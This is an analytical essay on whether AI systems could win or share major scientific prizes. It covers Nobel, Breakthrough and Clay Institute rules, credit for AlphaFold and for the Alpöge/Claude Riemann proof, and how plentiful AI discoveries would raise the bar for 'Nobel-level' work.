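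Anyone can nominate someone else for a Breakthrough Prize. There are no age limits, and the same person can win more than once, whereas nobody can win a second Fields Medal. A nomination needs basic biographical information, at least one letter of recommendation from a third party, and at least one of the candidate's publications from an academic database. An AI would struggle to meet the publication requirement because most journals don't accept AI systems as authors.

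The Breakthrough Prize Foundation invites past winners to help choose future ones. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, are on the 2027 life sciences committee. If an AI won a Breakthrough Prize in its own name, the foundation would have to decide whether to invite it too.

### Gravitational waves

The discovery of gravitational waves shows how differently two prizes can treat the same team. In September 2015 the American observatory LIGO detected ripples in space from two black holes that had collided more than a billion years earlier. The collaboration announced the discovery the following February.

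In May 2016, the Breakthrough Prize Foundation awarded a special prize of $3 million to 1,015 people for LIGO's detection of gravitational waves. LIGO's founders, Ronald Drever, Kip Thorne and Rainer Weiss, shared $1 million. The other $2 million went in equal shares of about $1,976 to 1,005 authors of the discovery paper and seven other scientists who had made important contributions.

The 2017 Nobel Prize in Physics went to three people, while the Breakthrough list had more than 1,000. Weiss received half the money, and Thorne and Barry Barish a quarter each. In *The problem with Nobel's 'rule of three'*, Hunt quotes the cosmologist Martin Rees, who said that when a committee singles out a few members of a team, it isn't always obvious that they are "the dominant figures."

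The two prizes also singled out different people. Drever was ineligible for the Nobel because he died in March 2017, seven months before the announcement. Barish had directed LIGO while his team built the detectors, but the Breakthrough Prize treated him as one of the 1,012 contributors and gave him about $2,000. He received a quarter of the Nobel for the same discovery.

If an AI had designed LIGO's detectors and picked the signal out of the noise, it would have had no realistic chance at one of the three Nobel places. The Breakthrough Prize had room for a thousand more names, but the foundation took nearly all of them from the discovery paper's author list, so the AI would first have needed a journal to accept it as an author.

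Even if an AI had been among the 1,015 winners, this wouldn't have shown much, because a place on the list doesn't distinguish the person who had the main idea from one who spent a few months calibrating a sensor. A prize is less useful as a milestone when an AI can more easily be included among its winners.

### One winner for IceCube

In 2026 the Nobel physics prize went to a single member of another large collaboration, Francis Halzen, who leads the IceCube Neutrino Observatory (IceCube, 2026). About 450 scientists at 58 institutions in 14 countries belong to the collaboration. The observatory uses light sensors in a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole to look for neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. The sensors record the faint flashes when a neutrino hits the ice.

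Halzen had the idea of turning the Antarctic ice into a detector, according to ABC News' *Scientist who hunts mysterious ghost particles in the Antarctic ice wins Nobel* (2026), but he didn't work it out alone. The Russian physicist Moisey Markov was the first to propose using large natural bodies of water or ice to detect neutrinos, according to Fattaruso's *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2026). John Learned of the University of Hawaii and Halzen co-wrote the 1988 paper that sketched the Antarctic version. The Academy cited Halzen for "decisive contributions" to the observatory and for the discovery of high-energy neutrinos from space.

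The three-person limit can't explain this result, because the Academy left two of the three places empty. It hadn't given the whole physics prize to one person since 1992. *Congratulations to Francis Halzen!* (4gravitons, 2026), a post on a former particle physicist's blog, offers only a guess at why it did so this time, and the Academy's papers on the decision will stay closed until at least 2076. The Academy could also have decided that the IceCube collaboration was eligible as an institution or association, but it didn't. Halzen treated the prize as belonging to the whole collaboration, calling it a great relief "to finally deliver the recognition that this great collaboration deserves."

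This is discouraging for people who want to see AI systems among the laureates. The Academy had room for two more humans but honoured only the person who had proposed the project and driven it forward, so AI systems may be left out even if it raises the limit as teams grow. If it treats AI-assisted work the same way, the prize will probably go to whoever thought of using an AI on the problem.

A discovery might also win no prize. In 2023 Peter Brzezinski, the secretary of the Nobel committee for chemistry, told Hunt that there were no plans to change the three-person rule. The committee asks outside experts to name the people who contributed most to a discovery, he said, and with time it can often narrow them down to a few. If it can't, "we are not able to propose a Prize to the Academy." Hunt mentions the mapping of the human genome, which involved hundreds of people and had not won a Nobel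 by then.

If an AI did the decisive work on a discovery and hundreds of people each contributed a little, a Nobel committee could have nobody to propose. The discovery would then go unrewarded because the AI had done so much of it, and a forecaster would be wrong to treat the missing prize as evidence that AI had not made a major discovery.

### The rules that come closest

The Breakthrough rules for physics and the life sciences come closest to admitting an AI contributor. They allow collaborations to win and don't limit the number of winners, and in physics the committee can choose a winner without a nomination. A team could list an AI among its members, and no published rule requires the foundation to remove it. The Breakthrough foundation could also change its rules more easily than the Nobel Foundation, because its founders, Yuri Milner and his wife Julia, are alive, while the Nobel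 Foundation has to interpret a will from 1895.

The Breakthrough rules still don't provide for an AI winner. In its 2026 call, the foundation invited people to nominate "another person", offered the physics prize to "an individual or individuals" and allowed any number of "scientists" to share it. On an ordinary reading, an AI used by a winning collaboration would be part of its equipment, like its sensors. For the AI to share the prize, the foundation would have to decide that it was a scientist, even if the collaboration listed it as a member.

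The Turing Award would be harder for an AI to win than the Breakthrough Prize, since the AI would have to be the "individual" itself or share the award with a few humans. The Fields Medal would be the hardest of the three because the committee has to assess a mathematician's promise as well as a theorem, even though the medal's official page lacks the Chern Medal's explicit restriction to natural persons.

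A literal criterion that accepts a Breakthrough Prize should therefore require the foundation to name the AI system itself as a laureate. Otherwise, a collaboration that lists an AI among its members could win, and the two sides of a bet could disagree about whether the AI had won too.

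## Who is honoured when AI did much of the work

Prize bodies have already dealt with science in which an AI did much of the work. AlphaFold's prizes went to people who built the system. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not yet won a prize, and the institute that offers $1 million for it is still discussing who deserves the credit.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a long chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. For half a century, researchers tried to calculate the shape from the order.

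AlphaFold2, the version behind the prizes, starts by looking up similar amino acid chains from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together as species evolve, they probably sit close together in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network uses these patterns to estimate which amino acids are neighbours, then calculates a position for each atom and a reliability score for each part of the structure. Google DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 structures that people had found by experiment.

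In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

In September 2022, the Breakthrough Prize Foundation gave one of its life sciences prizes to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for developing AlphaFold2, an AI method that predicts protein structures quickly and accurately. The main AlphaFold2 paper has 34 authors, so the foundation left out 32 of them, as well as the program.

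In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Hassabis and Jumper half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for protein structure prediction." David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half "for computational protein design." Hassabis and Jumper received their half four years after their result, which is very fast for a Nobel.

The Nobel citation is less clear than the Breakthrough one. It doesn't mention AI or AlphaFold, although strictly speaking the program made the predictions. Someone who read only the four-word citation could think that an AI had made the discovery and the Academy had credited the AI's owners.

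The rest of the Academy's material, by contrast, presents the AI as the scientists' tool. According to the press release, Hassabis and Jumper developed an AI model to solve a 50-year-old problem, and "with its help, they have been able to predict" the structures of nearly all the 200 million proteins that researchers had identified. In that sentence, the people predict the structures and the model helps them. The Academy's scientific background, a longer document for specialists, describes how the network works much as it would describe a new instrument. The Academy's account for the general public also mentions that Jumper's knowledge of proteins shaped the design of AlphaFold2.

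The prize was for building an AI, so it belongs with earlier prizes for tools. The 2017 chemistry prize went to three people who developed cryo-electron microscopy, a way of photographing frozen molecules, although the microscopes take the pictures. Michael Levitt shared the 2013 prize for computer models of chemical systems, and people credited the scientists rather than the computers.

The Academy didn't single out any of AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures as important, and people at DeepMind had chosen the problem, designed the network and decided which proteins to run it on. One could reasonably object that the program made discoveries of its own, since John Kendrew and Max Perutz won the 1962 chemistry prize for finding the structures of only two proteins, haemoglobin and myoglobin. But those structures were among the first that anyone had seen, and by 2020 a new structure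 was a routine result.

The 2024 physics prize is an even weaker example of a discovery by an AI. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won it for inventing kinds of neural network, mostly in the 1980s, and no AI system took part in that work.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The Riemann proof is a much harder case, because people didn't build Claude to prove this theorem and Claude supplied many of the ideas. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number, and the Riemann hypothesis puts the best possible limit on how far the true count can differ from that estimate. Formally, the hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line.

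Levent Alpöge, a number theorist and junior fellow at Harvard who works at Anthropic, published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no comments explaining what any of it was for.

In the note, Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas that both appeared in a simplified version of the problem, and that he guided Claude to the right setting for the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of this account.

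Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in a different setting, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of "many times over," so he and Claude arrived at the approach of imitating it with a long chain of objects called theta lifts. Claude proposed the chain's length, which grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes. Maier reads the note as crediting Claude with the whole decisive idea. Alpöge's wording is a little more careful. He writes that the ideas from the simplified version "led us" to look at such chains, and he credits Claude specifically with the length.

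He also admits that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, so he could not have produced the proof alone, at least not in this form. It is less clear whether Claude could have produced it without him. He chose the problem, had spent years learning the tools for it and found the setting in which the idea worked, but a model might have found another route.

The note is the best evidence on this question, but it isn't very good. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and he announced the proof one day after that company's stock-market debut. He addresses the timing and says the cynical explanation is false. The note also contains a rough timeline of the work, which Claude compiled. But mathematicians don't usually give away credit for the most famous problem in their field, so his willingness to credit Claude makes the note somewhat more credible.

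Other people have already begun to divide the credit differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the volunteers and developers behind the proof-checking software, refers to "Alpöge's proof" and congratulates him on the achievement, but doesn't mention Claude. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein calls the result the Alpöge/Claude proof on his website, and Mowshowitz put Claude's name first in his headline.

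### The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, dated September 2018, doesn't mention AI. Only the institute may interpret or change these rules. Its decisions are final, and it keeps its deliberations private for 50 years, as the Nobel bodies do.

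Nobody can submit a solution directly. The proof must first appear in a "Qualifying Outlet", normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. The journal needs a named editorial board, an editor who can identify suitable referees, a published refereeing process and a place on the publication list of MathSciNet, a database of mathematical research. An archive of code on Alpöge's website meets none of these requirements.

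A journal could publish a paper about the proof, but no referee is going to read a written version of the proof itself. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke and the real figure is about 60,000.

The institute can, however, relax or remove its conditions on the journal if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. Given the Lean verification, experts could give this advice very easily. The institute could perhaps even treat the archive as the publication, although nothing suggests that it plans to.

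At least two years must pass after publication, during which the proof has to survive "rigorous examination" by mathematicians around the world. It must also gain general acceptance, which the Clay institute judges from signs such as journal articles, books, conferences and other awards. Using other awards as evidence is awkward because, if the committee for the Breakthrough Prize in mathematics waited for the Clay institute's decision, each body could end up waiting for the other.

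The institute waits until then to decide whether the proof merits detailed consideration. If it does, the institute appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and makes its decision after the committee reports.

### Who could receive the million dollars

The institute can give a prize to "one person" or divide it among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs." An AI isn't legally a person and has no heirs. Including heirs makes the rules more generous than the Nobel statutes to mathematicians who die before the decision.

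A company might be eligible for the prize. The rules open it to any person who isn't a "disqualified person" under section 4946 of the US Internal Revenue Code, and that section covers certain corporations, partnerships and trusts as well as human beings. Another clause requires any person who seeks a prize to accept the authority of certain courts "for itself and its property." Anthropic could argue from this wording that a company counts as a person. However, the rules also use the word "heirs," which suggests that the drafters had humans in mind, and the institute would make the final decision. If it accepted the argument, the money would go to Anthropic rather than to Claude.

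The institute also has to consider whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it, and may include the people who did that earlier work in the award. It has awarded only one Millennium Prize, and the winner disagreed with how it credited earlier work. In 2010 it chose Grigori Perelman for his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about when a three-dimensional space is really a sphere. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that Perelman turned the money down because the institute had left out Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own.

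For the Riemann hypothesis, some of the earlier insights may come from a rival company's AI. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a determinant argument that OpenAI had announced. If an OpenAI model found that argument, two AIs would have contributed. The institute can't pay either one, so it would have to decide which people were responsible for each.

Another clause allows the institute to give no prize if it can't decide whether a solution is correct, whom to attribute it to, or whether an award is appropriate. The wording covers a dispute over credit between a mathematician and a model, though the drafters probably had disputes between mathematicians in mind. The institute could therefore accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that this proof is correct, but withhold the prize because it can't determine whose proof it is. It could reconsider if new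 information emerged, but only after another two years.

A human could even win the prize for a later proof. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo has been working on a different approach in a 940-page manuscript, which he says is far from ready and has a number of problems. Suppose he fixed them and a good journal published his paper in 2028, while Alpöge's proof was still too long for anyone to referee. Only Masullo would then have met the publication condition, though the institute would still have to consider the earlier proof.

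### The earliest possible payment

The two-year period begins with publication in a qualifying outlet, so the announcement in November 2026 doesn't start it. If a journal published the proof on 1 July 2027, which would be quick for a result of this size, the institute couldn't begin its own review until 1 July 2029. The rules set no time limit for the committee beyond "a reasonable time." If the committee and the institute took six months between them, the winner would hear on 1 January 2030, and the institute would have 90 days, until 1 April, to pay.

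The middle row of the table shows this example. The top row shows the case where the institute accepts the Lean archive itself as a publication, and the bottom row shows the case where a journal needs about two years.

| Qualifying publication | Earliest start of the institute's review | Deadline for payment after a six-month review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2028 | 18 August 2029 |
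| 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2029 | 1 April 2030 |
| 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2031 | 29 September 2031 |

The institute could take less than six months, but the dates in the middle column are firm unless it changes its rules. The top row is already generous. If a forecaster asked whether the institute would pay for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis before the end of 2027, the answer would be no, even if mathematicians had accepted the proof by then.

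Perelman's case suggests a longer wait. He posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians spent several years filling in the details, and the award came in 2010.

### The institute's two statements

The institute's first test of this kind came in September, when OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must always stay smooth. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's model had proved the equations "fatally flawed." About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic, and the mathematicians who coordinated them didn't contribute as experts in the subject.

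Credit for this result was in dispute before OpenAI announced it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied all the allegations. Even if Buckmaster is right, the Clay rule on earlier insights might not help him, because it covers only published insights.

In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* of 11 September 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute shared the excitement that the problem had "apparently been settled." It hoped for "waves of new human understanding" and described its evaluation process as deliberately unhurried. It did not name OpenAI or use the words "artificial intelligence", and referred only to "new technologies" that speed up research.

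OpenAI said it wouldn't seek the money. A mathematician who posts on Mastodon as theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that the institute could give the prize to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose earlier research programme had led to the success, since an AI can't receive it. Neither of them built or operated the AI. The suggestion was a casual remark and the institute hasn't endorsed it, but the rule on earlier insights seems to allow it.

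The Clay Mathematics Institute was more direct after the Riemann proof. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, it called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance." It acknowledged that it had written its rules when computers and formal proof-checking were far less developed, but it still considers the underlying principles valid, which it described as "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding."

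That last phrase goes further than the rules, which require general acceptance but never mention understanding. In 2018 hardly anyone would have thought to separate the two, because mathematicians accepted a proof after some of them had read and understood it. A Lean proof can be generally accepted even if nobody understands it. The institute has now made clear that such acceptance won't be enough, and it refers to a "required state of rigorous human understanding" as if the rules had always demanded one. Because the institute may interpret its own rules as it likes, they now effectively require human understanding.

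In its December statement, the institute is also careful about credit. It names Alpöge as the person who announced that a proof "had been found", without saying who found it. It discusses the growing power of AI in general terms but doesn't mention Claude. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, discussed the question in an interview on the YouTube channel Numberphile. *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the institute hasn't decided who should get the credit, and that it won't pay until mathematicians have extracted enough knowledge that humans can understand. Bridson also thought credit matters more to mathematicians than the money. Alpöge hasn't said whether he will claim the prize.

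### Whether to wait

Waiting periods used to be mainly for finding mistakes, and by that standard the result is already established. When Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, referees found a serious gap within months, and he needed about another year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it. A proof that passes Lean's checks can't have such a gap.

A computer-checked proof could still go wrong in two other ways. The code might prove a slightly different statement from the intended one, or it might exploit a fault in the checking software. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked for both problems in about a day. They confirmed with two separate tools that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted the wording. They then ran the proof through several checkers written by different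 people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) documents a separate check that Rubinstein ran on computers at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, and an independent checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million declarations that the main theorems depend on. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who kept a public record of the checks, put the chance that something was fishy at "approximately zero."

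The proof also already matters, though no one understands it yet. As Yates points out, mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof confirms all their conclusions at once. Number theorists can rely on these theorems without understanding the techniques in the proof, such as theta lifts.

The case for waiting is that the proof has so far given other mathematicians little they can use. The institute wants to reward new ideas, and it chose the seven problems in the hope that solving them would require ideas that could be used elsewhere. Maier observes that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the proof from beginning to end. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to it with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The 22 November version of the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright,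 so readers still have to trust the Lean code for those.

This may change quickly. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler and plans to write it up properly. By 25 November, Rubinstein was already checking a shortened version of the Lean proof. If mathematicians take a year to produce a readable account, the institute's two-year wait will have done little harm.

Waiting could also help with attribution, which nobody can judge properly without knowing which steps of the proof were hard and which were routine, and nobody knows that yet. Once mathematicians understand the proof, they might find that Alpöge's simplified version already contained the main idea and that Claude mostly did an enormous amount of technical work. Or they might find that the hard part came after the point at which Claude "far outpaced" him.

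I think the institute is right to take its time over the money, but its delay is no reason to doubt that the hypothesis has a proof. That proof already shows that AI can help to make a major mathematical discovery. How much of the discovery belongs to the AI is still an open question, and the institute may never answer it, since it doesn't publish its reasoning and only has to decide which humans to pay.

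### What an award reveals about the AI's share

In both cases the credit has gone, or seems likely to go, to people who built or operated the AI. AlphaFold's builders received the credit for its work. For the Riemann hypothesis, the obvious candidate is Alpöge, who operated Claude, and so far hardly anyone has proposed the engineers who trained it.

The difference makes sense. Hassabis and Jumper's team built AlphaFold to solve one problem, so its success was clearly theirs. Anthropic trained Claude to do many different things, and most of the people who worked on it probably never thought about the zeros of the zeta function. As more discoveries come from general-purpose systems, prizes will probably shift from builders to operators, who may have done very little. If the mathematicians who coordinated OpenAI's agents received the Navier-Stokes prize, it would be for a proof to which they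 hadn't contributed as experts.

The evidence for this pattern is thin, because AlphaFold is only one system and the committees that honoured it may have influenced each other. The Clay institute hasn't decided anything, and it could still name Claude in a citation, since its rules don't forbid it. But the eligibility rules push every prize body towards naming a human, or at most an organisation.

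This makes the winner's name nearly useless as evidence of how much of the work AI did. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that only humans are named in 99% of prizes for discoveries in which AI did a tenth of the work, and in 95% of those in which it did nine tenths. A forecaster who thought the two shares equally likely for a new discovery, then heard that only humans had won, should lower the chance that AI did nine tenths of the work from 50% to 49%.

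The documents that come with a prize can be more informative than the citation. The Academy's press release on AlphaFold made it fairly clear who had done what, although the citation did not. For the Riemann proof, the most useful document so far is a note that Alpöge wrote without any committee asking for it.

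## What level of importance a prize marks

A criterion that asks for a "Nobel-level" discovery relies on the Nobel committees' standard for how scientifically important a discovery must be. The committees have never defined that standard precisely, and it would rise if AI made important discoveries common.

### The standard in the statutes

Section 5 of the Nobel Foundation's statutes allows a prize only for work that experience or expert scrutiny has shown to be of "such outstanding importance as is manifestly intended by the will." An early handbook on Sweden, Project Runeberg's *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, contains the rule in nearly the same words.

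Nobel's will specifies the "most important" discovery in each field. This only ranks discoveries against each other, so a fairly modest one could come first in a bad year. Section 5 adds a minimum, "outstanding", but doesn't define how important a discovery must be to reach it. If no candidate meets the minimum, the prize-awarding body keeps the money until the following year and can then decide not to award the prize at all.

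Several prizes were not awarded between the wars, including physics in 1931 and 1934 and medicine in 1921 and 1925. These gaps are weak evidence of the quality of science at the time. The Academy chose no physics laureate for 1931, six years after Werner Heisenberg's first paper on quantum mechanics, and then gave him the 1932 prize for creating the subject. Every science prize since 1942 has been awarded, so the minimum standard has had no visible effect for more than 80 years.

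The words "by experience" could help an AI qualify. If an AI designed a drug that cured thousands of patients, experience would show its importance even if no expert could explain how it worked. The Clay institute, by contrast, wants people to understand a result before it pays.

Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, uses more specific criteria than the statutes. He told Scientific American that he asks whether a discovery is useful, has had a large impact and opens a door to new science. The 2026 chemistry prize fits these criteria well. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and chemists had wondered for over a century how one form could take over spontaneously. Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai developed reactions in which this happens. According to ABC News' *Nobel Prize in chemistry awarded for research solving 'mirror image' mystery*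 (2026), the Academy called their discoveries decisive for chemists who design reactions for making medicines.

Nordén's tests, which are one chemist's description of what he looks for, fit physics less well. Halzen won even though his neutrinos from deep space are useful only to other physicists, so the physics committee evidently doesn't require usefulness.

The tests can also give different results at different times. In October 2026 OpenAI published a slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, the calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in that release could do new things with them, some of practical value. The algorithm therefore fails the usefulness test today but might make new work possible later, so two judges who both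 followed Nordén could disagree about it now and agree in ten years.

### Six places a year

Section 4 of the statutes limits each prize to two works, meaning separate achievements. The three science prizes can therefore honour at most six a year, however many deserve it.

Scientific American's *How Does Sharing a Nobel Prize Work?* gives the 2020 physics prize as an example of a shared prize. Roger Penrose received half of it for showing that general relativity predicts black holes. Reinhard Genzel and Andrea Ghez shared the other half for finding a supermassive compact object at the centre of our galaxy. The three physics laureates in 2025 shared the prize for a single discovery, so the number of winners doesn't show how many works a prize honours.

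The table extends that article's breakdown from 2023 to 2026 and corrects a slip in its medicine figures.

| Prize, 1901–2026 | One winner | Two winners | Three winners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 48 | 33 | 39 | 120 |
| Chemistry | 63 | 26 | 29 | 118 |
| Medicine | 40 | 36 | 41 | 117 |
| All three | 151 | 95 | 109 | 355 |

A prize covers one work if it has a single winner, and one or two works if it has two or three winners. The science prizes have therefore honoured between 355 and 559 works in 126 years, or roughly three to four and a half a year.

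Now suppose that people keep making four discoveries a year of the old prizewinning standard, AI makes 5, 50 or 500 more that are just as good, and the committees fill all six places.

| AI discoveries a year | All discoveries of the old standard | Share that can win | Without a prize after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 67% | 30 |
| 50 | 54 | 11% | 480 |
| 500 | 504 | 1.2% | 4,980 |

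If AI made 500 prizeworthy discoveries a year, each year would produce about as many as the committees have honoured since 1901. A discovery as important as insulin, which won in 1923, could lose because six others that year were better. The prize would then measure a discovery's rank among its rivals, and winning would require a far more important discovery than it used to. Counting AI's prizes wouldn't distinguish 50 discoveries a year from 500, because no more than six could win in either case.

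The table assumes that the discoveries are spread across the three fields in a way that lets as many as possible win. If all five in the second row were in chemistry, at most two could win that year.

The Foundation could amend section 4 to allow a few more winning works, but the settlement with Nobel's heirs would still cap each prize at three parts, for a total of nine works a year. With 504 candidates, the share that could win would rise from 1.2% to 1.8%.

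A committee could also define a "work" more broadly and honour the system that made all 500 discoveries. The Academy did something like this with AlphaFold when it awarded half of one prize for a method that had predicted 200 million structures. But a forecaster couldn't judge from such a prize how important any one discovery was.

Omar Yaghi made a similar argument when Grove interviewed him. Before AI, he said, scientists "operated in a world of scarcity," where a new material with one magnificent property could start a field and win a Nobel. He expects AI to produce many such results. Future prizes would then go to those who make a major impact on society, perhaps with a team to work out what a discovery does and connect it with the world. On this view, the porous crystals that won Yaghi his prize might not win one in 2045.

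Part of that rise would be fair. If an AI invented a hundred crystals that all capture carbon dioxide, each would matter less because the other ninety-nine could replace it. But if it found cures for a hundred different diseases, each cure would be worth as much to its patients as if it were the only one. A "Nobel-level" criterion would get harder to meet in both cases, unless it were tied to the prizes of particular years.

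### The surplus in mathematics

Mathematics may already have this surplus. In the LessWrong forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and over 60 times the average pace of those years. The earlier record for a single year was four.

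If mathematics had a Nobel Prize with the same limit of two works a year, honouring all 32 solutions would take at least 16 years.

The post found no sign that AI tends to solve problems that need only a clever counterexample, which often teaches mathematicians less than a general proof. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

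On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) rated at least three of these results at "Fields Medal level" and estimated very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Each round of Fields Medals has at most four winners, so one day's release could nearly have filled a round if the medal were for theorems and the winners were eligible.

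A count of solved problems doesn't directly measure importance. How often papers mention a problem shows how famous it is, and some problems are famous because they are old and easy to state. *The fall of the theorem economy*, by Bessis, opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." By Thurston's standard, the importance of the 32 solutions depends on what people learn from them, which nobody knows yet for many of them.

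Lists of open problems also get harder as the easier problems are solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems that Paul Erdős posed, hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). If that happens, an AI could keep getting better and still solve fewer of the remaining problems each year.

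So far this surplus is mostly in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where research doesn't require growing cells or waiting for clinical trials. For physics, chemistry and medicine, the row with five AI discoveries is probably a better guide to the next few years than the row with 500.

### Where prizes and importance come apart

Most scientists can never win a Nobel because the prizes don't cover their subjects. The committees sometimes interpret the subjects broadly, as the Academy did for neural networks in 2024, but an important result in pure mathematics or computing is normally ineligible. Requiring "the Nobel Prize of mathematics" instead would leave the standard unclear, because people have used that phrase for both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, an annual Norwegian award with no age limit that usually honours a long career.

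The committees have also passed over some of the most important work in their fields. Dmitri Mendeleev died in 1907 without a prize for the periodic table. Albert Einstein's prize singled out his law of the photoelectric effect, and he never received one for relativity. Prizes for mistaken findings are rarer, but Johannes Fibiger won the 1926 medicine prize for reporting that a parasitic worm caused cancer in rats, which turned out to be wrong.

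Nobel's wording differs between fields too. He asked for a "discovery or invention" in physics, a "discovery or improvement" in chemistry and only a "discovery" in medicine. Under a strict reading, an AI that invented a better brain scanner would have a stronger claim to the physics prize than to the medicine prize. In practice the difference is smaller, since the 2026 medicine prize went to three scientists whose work led to a tool for studying the brain with light.

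The committees also divide credit differently. A single person has won 53% of the chemistry prizes but only 34% of those in medicine.

The biggest problem for a resolution criterion is that the winning discoveries vary so much in importance. Quantum mechanics changed all of physics and much of chemistry, while many other prizes honoured work that only specialists remember. If a criterion requires a discovery "as important as those the prize rewards," one judge could compare an AI's result with the typical winning discovery and another with the least important one. The wording would support either reading, but the second judge would accept far more discoveries.

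### Hell's argument about recognising what matters

Stefan Hell uses the Vikings, who reached America without changing the world, to argue about what counts as a discovery. He told Grove that a truly creative scientist "has to recognise what is worthwhile and what isn't" and then show how it will change science. He said some people came very close to Nobel-winning discoveries and didn't notice. He expects AI to produce all sorts of answers, but thinks a person will have to understand when it is right, confirm the finding in a laboratory and make sure the world knows.

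The history of the prizes doesn't fully support Hell. Somebody has to recognise that a discovery matters, but it need not be the discoverer. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up a faint hiss in a radio antenna that they couldn't explain. Physicists at Princeton recognised it as radiation left over from the Big Bang, but the Academy gave Penzias and Wilson half of the 1978 physics prize. Hell's own example of Columbus has the same difficulty, because Columbus thought he was on his way to India.

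People recognised the importance of famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis without Claude's help. This makes a proof easy to judge, but it also means that the AI didn't show the skill Hell describes. The same is true of the October release, for which people chose the 4,000 problems.

Hell's argument is much stronger when the finding is a surprise. Yaghi said that most of what ChatGPT produced for his laboratory was obvious, but that his team would never have thought of a few of its suggestions. His team had to pick out those few and test them. Ross King went further in 2025, saying that a language model "doesn't even know what it's doing is science."

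There is some evidence on the other side. James Zou and his colleagues at Stanford built a system that searches biological data for things researchers have missed. Given a published paper and its data, the system found that certain immune cells in people with COVID-19 are more likely to swell as they die, which the original researchers hadn't explored. This finding is far from Nobel level, but the system made it unprompted. Laboratory confirmation can also be partly automated. Coscientist, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, already plans chemical reactions and runs them on robotic equipment.

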